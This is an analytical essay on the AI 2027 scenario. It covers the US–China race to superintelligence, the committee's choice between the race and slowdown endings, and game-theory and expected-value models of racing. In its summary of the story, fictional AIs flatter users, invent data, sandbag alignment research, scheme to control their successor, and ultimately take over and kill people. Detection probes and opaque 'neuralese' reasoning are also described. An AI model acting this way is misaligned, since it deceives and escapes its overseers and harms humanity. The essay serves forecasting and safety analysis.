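# Scenarios of a US–China race to superintelligence with race and slowdown endings

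## What AI 2027 is and how its story reaches the branching point

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company and a fictional Chinese one as they race to build superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and US officials has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. The committee carries on in the "race" ending, and stops and rebuilds in the "slowdown" ending.

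Four of the five authors supplied the content: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI safety advocacy organization; and Romeo Dean, who specializes in chip production. The fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote their draft in a livelier style. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he disclaims credit for the forecast itself. Much of the early interest came from Kokotajlo's record, although one good forecast is weak evidence for the next. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, he published a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. Among its errors, Alexander mentions a wave of AI propaganda that never arrived and export controls that came about two years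 earlier than Kokotajlo expected.

### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in *AI 2027* that they started from the present and wrote what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, "many times", until they had a version they found plausible. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical research.

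These exercises are four-hour simulations for 8 to 14 people. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they start in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that can replace its best programmers and China has already stolen it. Most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen every time, an invasion of Taiwan sometimes, and a third world war in a few cases. The exercises can inform a guess about what governments would do after April 2027, but they aren't evidence for the theft or the close race, because every run assumes both. The past participants the group mentions are researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. It mentions nobody from the Chinese government or a Chinese developer, so the forecast is probably less reliable about Beijing's moves than about US ones.

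The authors wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome, and they built it by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from roughly the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice in October 2027, but they don't recommend the path that follows from it, and they say they disagree with many of the decisions in both branches. They made their own recommendation later, in July 2026, when they called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Some outside readers trust the hopeful branch even less than its authors do. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an otherwise admiring essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence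 to be extremely dangerous, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the technology an even chance of existing, were later because their forecasts had a long tail of slow outcomes. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match top human experts across the board, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By January 2026 those had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Alexander says 2027 stayed after Kokotajlo's median had slipped because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and the text would have been annoying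 to change. He suggests reading the story as something like an 80th-percentile fast case. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later estimated that real progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the story.

The calendar year matters less to the strategic argument than the intervals between events. If the whole story moved to 2030, the committee would face the same question, as long as the two developers were still as close together and AI still sped up AI research as much. A smaller speedup would change the argument more, because a lead of a few months would then represent much less progress.

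### 2025 and 2026: two projects take shape

AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its leading American developer to avoid singling out a real one. In late 2025, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is also fictional. OpenBrain spends heavily on compute, the processing power used to train and run AIs. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, and OpenBrain's new data centers will be able to train a single model with 10²⁸. The company concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research, so that each generation helps to build the next, and hopes to beat both China and its American rivals this way.

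AI 2027 uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, which OpenBrain reaches in early 2026, a week of research yields what a week and a half would have yielded without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run. It covers only algorithms, the methods that turn compute into ability, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its ordinary pace. A multiplier of *m* therefore speeds up overall progress by roughly (*m* + 1)/2, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI advance about five times as fast. High multipliers also use up the available gains sooner. If human researchers would reach hard limits after five to ten years, AIs working at a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

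| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

China enters the race in earnest in mid-2026. It has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from a mix of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. China's General Secretary, who had long preferred manufacturing to software, now commits fully and begins to nationalize AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent and share ideas, data and compute. A heavily guarded development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant receives more than 80% of the country's new AI chips.

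In AI 2027, China centralizes its compute to make up for having less of it. By August 2027 American companies together hold 70% of the world's compute, but they are competing with one another, and OpenBrain has only 20%. DeepCent, with almost all of China's compute, has 10%. American companies therefore have seven times as much compute as China, but OpenBrain has only twice as much as DeepCent. The White House draws up a plan to centralize American compute as well, by taking data centers from trailing companies and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%.

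### 2027: the theft and the speedup

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments. Tests show that if it escaped, it could probably copy itself onto other machines and survive there, though they can't show whether it would try. OpenBrain keeps it in-house. Only about 200 employees, 50 government officials and the Chinese spies among them know what it can do. In February the company briefs the government, and the President considers options up to nationalizing OpenBrain. His advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he settles for stricter security requirements.

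They come too late, because China steals Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, that same month. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because the development zone has cut its outside connections, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Much of the later plot depends on this theft, which keeps DeepCent from falling far behind OpenBrain. Without Agent-2, DeepCent would have had half of OpenBrain's compute and weaker AIs to help with research, and its lag would presumably have grown beyond the six months of mid-2026.

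OpenBrain finishes Agent-3 in March and runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This workforce only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because coding was never the sole bottleneck and experiments still need compute. Earlier models reasoned in written English, which researchers could read. Agent-3 instead passes long strings of numbers back to itself, a format AI 2027 calls "neuralese", and people have to ask the model for a translation. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that automate research still thought in mostly honest English, misbehavior would be far easier to notice and the story would look "importantly different and more optimistic".

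That matters because of alignment, the question of whether an AI has the goals its developers meant to give it. OpenBrain writes the intended goals and rules into a document called the Spec and trains its models to follow it. Researchers can't look inside a model to check whether the training worked, so they have to judge by its behavior. During training, Agent-3 flatters users, hides failures and sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training continues, but the safety team can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as misaligned but not plotting against the company, and says it produces whatever looks good to the people grading it.

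By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute, and they wake each day to another week's worth of progress. In July trailing American companies that can't keep up push for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but it already has the President's support. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, to the public. The product is extremely useful, but the company is unpopular, with 60% of Americans disapproving of it and 25% approving.

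In August, these developments lead White House officials to ask whether a six-month lead in AI would let one country disable another's defenses, and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They tighten the chip controls again and ask the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI "goes rogue". Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but officials generally prefer to widen the American lead.

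China's leaders see the situation in much the same way, but from a worse position. DeepCent is two months behind, and its AIs give it a progress multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. At the multipliers OpenBrain reaches over that summer, two months is equivalent to something like two to four years of algorithmic progress at the old human pace. China's last spy inside OpenBrain has just been caught, and the new export rules make the gap more likely to grow. Some Chinese officials want to attempt another theft. Others urge action against Taiwan, where one manufacturer, TSMC, makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. The Chinese government also approaches American diplomats about a treaty, without success.

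### The case against Agent-4

Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed. OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as more seriously misaligned than Agent-3. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. A small part was meant to reward honesty, but where answers weren't easy to check, it rewarded seeming honest as much as being honest. Agent-4 knows its goals differ from OpenBrain's and schemes to protect them. Rather than try to escape, it does its work, earns trust, and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 and ignore the Spec.

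OpenBrain's safety team finds two kinds of evidence against Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, which is odd unless they had been deliberately doing that research badly. Probes that monitor the model's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover, even during unrelated tasks. Both findings could have innocent explanations, since prompts and perturbations often have strange effects on AI systems and the probes are known to raise false alarms. But the researchers think the evidence as a whole is damning, and they write a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to build something more transparent.

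AI 2027 is generous to OpenBrain in having it catch Agent-4's scheming. In a side note, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they find it very plausible that nobody would catch scheming of this kind, given how capable Agent-4 is and how uncertain they are about the effort a real company would put into looking. Without the catch, there would be no memo and no decision to make, so OpenBrain already needs some luck to reach the branching point where the slowdown ending starts.

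In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem. Foreign allies learn how little the US government has told them. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins the call. The White House fears both the AI and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It considers replacing the CEO but backs off when employees protest. Instead it sets up an Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and several government officials.

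The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are now happening in weeks, that the project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government either sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both look extreme and unlikely. As a compromise, the CEO proposes giving Agent-4 extra safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at nearly full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

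In the race ending, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4. The US government deploys Agent-5 throughout its own ranks, the military and a new robot economy. Once Agent-5 no longer needs people, it kills them with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, takes over its American rivals' compute, and builds a superintelligence that obeys the Oversight Committee. That superintelligence makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, and the world then grows rich under American dominance.

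### Three games

The committee disagrees partly about Agent-4 and partly about what China's DeepCent would do if OpenBrain stopped. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses, has three standard models for problems like this. Each has two players, who can either hold back or push ahead.

The **prisoner's dilemma** takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. If both confess, each serves five. Confessing is better for a suspect whatever the other one does (freedom instead of one year, or five years instead of ten), so both confess and serve longer than if they had both stayed silent. A promise to stay silent is worth little unless something punishes the suspect who breaks it.

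In the **stag hunt**, or assurance game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so neither hunter has a reason to cheat if the other also hunts stag, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone catches nothing. The game has two stable outcomes, in which both hunt stag or both hunt hare. Which one occurs depends on what each hunter expects the other to do, so good information about the other's behavior can be enough to bring about the better outcome.

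In the game of **Chicken**, two drivers speed toward each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both may die. A driver who is sure the other will go straight does best to swerve. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that he can't or won't turn, but there is a danger that both will commit themselves to going straight.

The table ranks the four outcomes from one player's point of view. Holding back stands for keeping silent, hunting the stag or swerving.

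| Game | Both hold back | Only this player pushes ahead | Only the other pushes ahead | Both push ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Second | Best | Worst | Third |
| Stag hunt | Best | Second (tied) | Worst | Second (tied) |
| Chicken | Second | Best | Third | Worst |

Two countries that can each slow down or race could be playing any of these games. A government faces a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks that superintelligence will obey whoever builds it first and that losing the race is the worst outcome. If it comes to believe that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably obey nobody, winning the race is no longer the best outcome, and its position starts to resemble a stag hunt.

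## What each side stands to gain or lose when the committee votes

The committee hears the same briefing in both endings, but four of its ten members want to slow down in one and six in the other, so the outcome depends on two people. *AI 2027* doesn't identify them. It attributes the slowdown to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment, but the leak, the public anger and the evidence against Agent-4 all come before the vote and are the same in both endings. With a vote this close, modest differences in what a few people believe and want are enough to change the outcome.

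### What the Americans want

OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 because it believes the model is probably working against the company. Besides running the noise tests and the probes, the team has deliberately trained some models to be misaligned to see whether its methods would correct them. The worst of these models pretended to be aligned during training and testing, then behaved very differently afterwards. This suggests that the CEO's compromise of extra training and monitoring wouldn't help much if Agent-4 were misaligned, though it doesn't show that Agent-4 is.

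Company leaders are interested in the team's proposal but think the evidence is circumstantial. Since the spring, OpenBrain has generally assumed that its methods work well enough and that doubters have to prove otherwise. The argument that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm while Agent-3 monitors it in a secure data center is also weak, because Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and is much smarter than its monitors. The leaders mainly fear that pausing alone would give China the lead, "and with it, control over the future". They worry less about American competitors, which in July were only approaching what OpenBrain had in January and are further behind than DeepCent with its stolen model.

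Real companies make similar arguments about China. Anthropic (2026) urged policymakers to tighten controls on Chinese developers' access to compute, so that democracies could "secure a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". Anthropic has a commercial interest in limits on its competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. An American company could also want a commanding lead without wanting to race to the end, because the lead could give it more room to slow down.

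The summary of AI 2027 adds a motive that nobody mentions at the briefing. The OpenBrain leaders and senior defense officials who make the decision "stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down their research". A slowdown could therefore be good for the United States and still bad for the people voting on it. The prospect of losing power could also affect how they read ambiguous evidence, since it gives them a reason to find the case against Agent-4 inconclusive.

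In the slowdown ending, some committee members later fantasize about using the AIs to take over the world. They tell themselves that they have to act before somebody else does, which is the same reasoning that drives the race with China. An executive fears that the President will make the AIs loyal to himself, and the President fears that an unelected CEO already controls them.

The White House's main reason to keep going is its belief that it will "catastrophically lose to China" if it stops developing more capable AI. But the President also worries that the AIs may be flattering him, as politicians do before they betray him, and his officials fear that OpenBrain has become too powerful. The intelligence agencies' main concern about rogue AI is that an escaped AI would ally with a foreign adversary in return for protection. Setting up the committee gives the White House more control over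 OpenBrain, and a slowdown would please voters.

The public mostly wants less AI. By October AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority because of job losses, misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Neither the public nor these legislators have a vote on the committee. AI 2027 argues that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. That leaves the executive branch, so public anger matters only as far as the committee's officials respond to it.

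### China's position and the two "extreme" options

China is behind, so its leaders have even more reason than Washington to fear losing the race. In the race ending, the General Secretary understands by November that sufficiently advanced American AI could easily bring about regime change in China. Chinese safety researchers have also presented a case for misalignment that has him "genuinely scared". A treaty would reduce both dangers. For the Americans, slowing down reduces the danger from Agent-4 but, in their view, increases the danger from China.

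The committee has two ways to slow down without giving up the lead, and both "seem extreme and unlikely". One is to sabotage the Chinese project, which would probably require military strikes. Most of DeepCent's compute is at a nuclear power plant, and it's hard to see how the United States could bomb the plant without risking a war between two nuclear powers.

The other option is a last-minute treaty. American diplomats noted in August that large data centers are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties could be a starting point, but they had not settled how to monitor and enforce an agreement. Those obstacles are real, but a treaty looks unlikely to the committee largely because its own government did not take up China's earlier requests for talks. If Washington had done so in August, negotiators would have had about two months before the vote.

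### How a change of belief changes the game

The committee chooses only for the United States, and the result also depends on what China does. In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is the American ranking and the second is the Chinese.

The hawks assume that superintelligence will obey whoever builds it. If only one country races, that country controls the future. If both slow down, neither gains on the other. If both race, either could win, and the contest is dangerous for everyone.

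| | China slows down | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **America slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 they could get by slowing down together.

American officials in *AI 2027* mostly don't welcome a treaty that both sides could enforce, though a hawk with these rankings should. They would rather widen their lead, and when China offers major concessions in November, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Their resistance makes more sense if they rank a race between both countries above a mutual slowdown, because they expect to win. Swapping the American 2 and 3 in the table produces a game called Deadlock, in which America prefers racing even to a slowdown it knows China would honor. China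 expects to lose the race, so it still prefers the mutual slowdown. A treaty then benefits only China, which has to offer America something extra to get one.

Now suppose that the committee's preferences stay the same. Its members would most like America to control superintelligence. Their second choice is a balance between the two countries, their third is Chinese control, and the outcome they like least is an AI that nobody controls. What changes is that they come to believe Agent-4 is misaligned and that any AI built in a hurry, including China's, would probably be misaligned too. Racing alone then offers a small chance of the best outcome and a large chance of the worst. Slowing down together gives both countries time to build AI that they can control, so it becomes the best option available. If Chinese leaders believe the same, the table looks like this:

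| | China slows down | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **America slows down** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two countries are in something close to a stag hunt. Neither wants to race if it's confident that the other will slow down. But a country that expects its rival to race still does best by racing, since the rival's AI might turn out to be obedient. The game differs from the textbook version, in which a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, because racing against a rival is worse than racing alone. Two hurried projects are more likely to lose control than one.

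A mutual slowdown works only if both countries fear misalignment. If only the Americans do, China still prefers to race whatever America does, and America's best reply is to race as well. In the race ending the reverse is true, and by November the General Secretary is frightened but the American leadership isn't. Even a shared fear may not be enough. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but presses on because it has "no way to slow down without falling further behind".

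Real debates about a slowdown run into the same difficulty. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes a common objection that the United States couldn't make sure China was slowing down too, so it would have to race. Some who raise it favor a slowdown in principle, like hunters who would prefer the stag but don't trust the other hunter to show up. There are signs of similar thinking in China. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a leading Beijing university, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI but argues that no country can manage some of its most serious risks alone. One institute's view is only weak evidence of what the government would do.

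The safety team wants OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 whether or not China stops, and the stag hunt doesn't fully justify that request. Slowing down alone could still make sense if an AI built in a hurry is almost certain to escape control, because then it hardly matters who builds it and America would lose very little by slowing down. It could also make sense if America has enough spare time or compute to slow down for a while and stay ahead. Otherwise, the decision depends on how likely an AI takeover is and how much worse it would be than Chinese control. A committee member who thought the two equally bad and expected China to race would have no reason to give up the lead, however strong the evidence against Agent-4.

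Both tables also assume that winning the race is decisive, which may be wrong. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* questions whether AI would clearly give one country a decisive advantage, since new weapons would face existing deterrents. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, likewise argues that a country with AGI wouldn't automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. If winning isn't decisive, the two countries would choose between racing and slowing down many times. Each could then respond to cheating in one round by racing in the next, which makes cooperation easier even in a prisoner's dilemma.

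The reviewer also objects to the race ending's "jubilant" committee, arguing that nobody in government would feel that way about a coming victory because undermining a nuclear power's deterrent is extremely dangerous. The summary of AI 2027 partly supports this by warning that a country facing "effective surrender" may go to war instead. An American leader who took that risk seriously would have another reason to prefer a mutual slowdown to racing alone. But the reviewer concedes that the perception of a decisive advantage could alone start an arms race.

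### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In the story, the committee knows that China is racing. Analysts disagree about how likely a real committee would be to face such a rival.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a dialogue between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) says the Skeptic came out ahead because private companies were driving most Chinese AI development while officials focused on practical uses. ChinaTalk warned that this was only a snapshot. Later that year, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the idea of a race to AGI "a powerful, yet misleading narrative" and argued that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first.

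Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued more fully in testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers don't aim for AGI. They want to use AI throughout manufacturing, healthcare, science and government, and they care most about efficient models, wide adoption, and robots and other physical machines. The spending figures fit this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But the lower spending may not reflect lower ambition, because Chinese companies have less capital and export controls limit the chips they can buy. Chan also describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China self-sufficient in chips. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power might well start with such a program.

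The strongest disagreement comes from Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. It cites an institute for general AI that Beijing's city government backed in 2020, President Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, and a national plan from August 2025 with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It also cites Alibaba's chief executive, who has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The article's best argument is that deployment and frontier research support each other, so an emphasis on deployment doesn't show indifference to AGI. The evidence for an urgent national push is weaker, because much of it consists of local competitions and subsidies, or general calls for breakthroughs that the article interprets as references to AGI.

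The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks it was reasonable to read the term that way in 2017 but that this reading is harder to defend now. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 treats AGI separately from general-purpose models and calls for exploring ways to develop it. Yet the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it will soon transform everything. Many of the Chinese scientists Qian quotes expect AGI to require robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer than the American route of having AI automate AI research.

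Qian also warns against relying on what Chinese companies and officials say about AGI. Automating research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and Chinese developers are doing it without using American terms for it. In February 2026 the developer MiniMax reported that AI was generating 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Chinese developers could therefore end up close behind the Americans even if Beijing never decides to race. According to a 2026 article in The Wire China, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 surprised observers who had assumed from Beijing's focus on deployment that Chinese developers weren't working at the frontier.

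In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary commits to the race only in mid-2026, when hawks in the Party persuade him that he can't ignore it any longer. Evidence that China wasn't racing in 2025 therefore doesn't refute the forecast. Better evidence against it would be a Chinese government that saw AI becoming decisive and still didn't change course.

AI Futures Project expects the push to take the form of a single national project mainly because of compute. *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, with both countries' chips spread over many companies. Pooling is the obvious way for China to compete. If 10 of its 15 percentage points went to one project, that project would come fairly close to a leading American company with 15–20%. AI Futures Project calls this fast and nearly complete centralization a conservative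 assumption, because the group was answering critics who thought it had underestimated China. A weaker push would leave America further ahead. The group chose the assumption partly to give China a good chance of keeping up, so it shouldn't be read purely as a prediction about Beijing's intentions.

One of them, Scott Alexander, has since moved closer to the skeptics. He puts American compute at ten times China's and growing in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He also argues that China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy focused on applications, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*.

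By 2026 a few details resembled the story. DeepSeek had become partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), but Chinese developers still treated AGI as one long-term goal among several and defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work". In August, CNAS concluded that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but wasn't the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. The evidence suggests that China wants to stay near the frontier but hasn't committed itself to reaching superintelligence first. If so, an American slowdown would be less dangerous than the hawks think, because a rival that caught up wouldn't necessarily race ahead.

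The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* warns that the United States may create the race it says it wants to avoid, and challenges supporters of racing to explain what they would do after winning, when their rivals would be only a year or two behind. Export controls give the warning some support. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration introduced them partly to secure a lead over China in AGI, and Chan says they helped push Beijing into its all-out effort to make its own chips. If Washington wrongly believes that China is racing and races in response, it gives China a good reason to start.

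## When a leader has reason to slow down

The rankings in the last section can't settle whether America should slow down alone, because that depends on how likely each outcome is and how much better one is than another. An expected-value calculation accounts for both by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose that either America or China builds superintelligence first, and that the winner's AI either stays under human control or takes over. To the committee, a safe American victory is worth 1 and a takeover by either country's AI is worth 0. A safe Chinese victory is worth *v*, somewhere in between. Let *q* be the chance that China wins, *p* the chance that the American AI takes over if America wins, and *r* the chance that the Chinese AI takes over if China wins. A choice is then worth

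(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *r*)*v*

The first term covers cases where America wins and keeps control of its AI, and the second covers cases where China does. Slowing down lowers *p* but raises *q*.

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. In all four rows *v* is 0.3, and slowing down raises China's chance of winning from 10% to 40%. The two committees differ only in how dangerous they think the AIs are.

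| Committee | Choice | *q* | *p* | *r* | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried | Race | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.279 |
| Worried | Slow down | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.456 |
| Unworried | Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.837 |
| Unworried | Slow down | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.678 |

For the worried committee, racing is worth (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3), or 0.279. Slowing down cuts America's chance of winning by a third, but it more than doubles the chance that America keeps control if it wins, from 30% to 70%. For the unworried committee, slowing down reduces the chance of winning just as much but raises the chance of keeping control only from 90% to 95%, so it isn't worthwhile.

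With the other numbers fixed, slowing down is the better choice for the worried committee as long as China's resulting chance of winning stays below about 69%. For the unworried committee, the limit is about 17%. A lead lowers *q* for a leader that slows down. If DeepCent were two years behind, OpenBrain could spend six months on safety with little danger of losing first place, whereas with a two-month lead it probably couldn't. A large enough lead would persuade even the unworried committee to slow down. If slowing down raised China's chances only from 10% to 12%, its value to that committee would be 0.868, which is higher than the value of racing.

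A committee member who considers Chinese control as bad as an AI takeover has a *v* of zero, but may still have good reason to risk part of the lead. With the worried committee's other numbers, slowing down is the better choice for this member as long as *q* is below about 61%.

Members may also be unsure which row of the table applies. Someone who thinks the two sets of numbers are equally likely gets 0.558 from racing and 0.567 from slowing down, almost a tie. Slowing down becomes the better choice for anyone who thinks the worried numbers are more than about 47% likely. These figures depend on the invented inputs, but they illustrate how a 6–4 vote could go either way on the same evidence.

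*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. The unworried committee does this when it accepts a 10% chance of takeover instead of 5%, because the safer option would raise the chance that China wins by 30 percentage points, and the committee cares more about that.

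### Racing to the precipice

The calculation treats China's behavior as fixed, but a rival may cut corners because the leader does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams that each choose their precautions taking the others into account.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the winner's *s* corresponds to 1 − *p* above. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. This makes *e* equal to 1 − *v*, or 0.7 for the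 committees above. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own.

The effect of a lead is clearest when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win by dropping its safety just below *s* − Δ, and its AI then works with probability of about *s* − Δ. If the runner-up holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which the runner-up values at (1 − *e*)*s*. The two options are equally good for the runner-up when *s* = Δ/*e*, and if the leader chose any more safety than that, the runner-up would undercut it.

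In this model, a larger lead lets the leader choose more safety, and how much more depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.7, a lead of 0.35 lets it choose a safety level of 50%, and a lead of 0.7 or more lets it be completely safe. A leader that is only just ahead takes almost no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. A developer can be unsure of its own capability even if it knows exactly what staff and computers it has, because it may not know how hard AI is to build. The next table applies their formulas to a few cases.

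| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Halving enmity cuts the risk in the last two columns by a little under half compared with the first row. Lowering the maximum capability raises the risk, because skill then matters less and a team gains more by skimping on safety.

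Adding teams usually increases the danger too. A team that cuts corners accepts extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer with five teams, so it has less to lose. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

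*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. If the market is big enough, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Both models give some support to merging American projects, but DeepCent would still be in the race.

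Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that their model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that learn they are close have a reason to undercut each other on safety. Knowing the rival's capability is never safer than knowing only one's own at the highest enmity, but it can be at lower enmity. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a weak team may discover that it is too far behind for the extra risk to be worthwhile.

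### Luck and information

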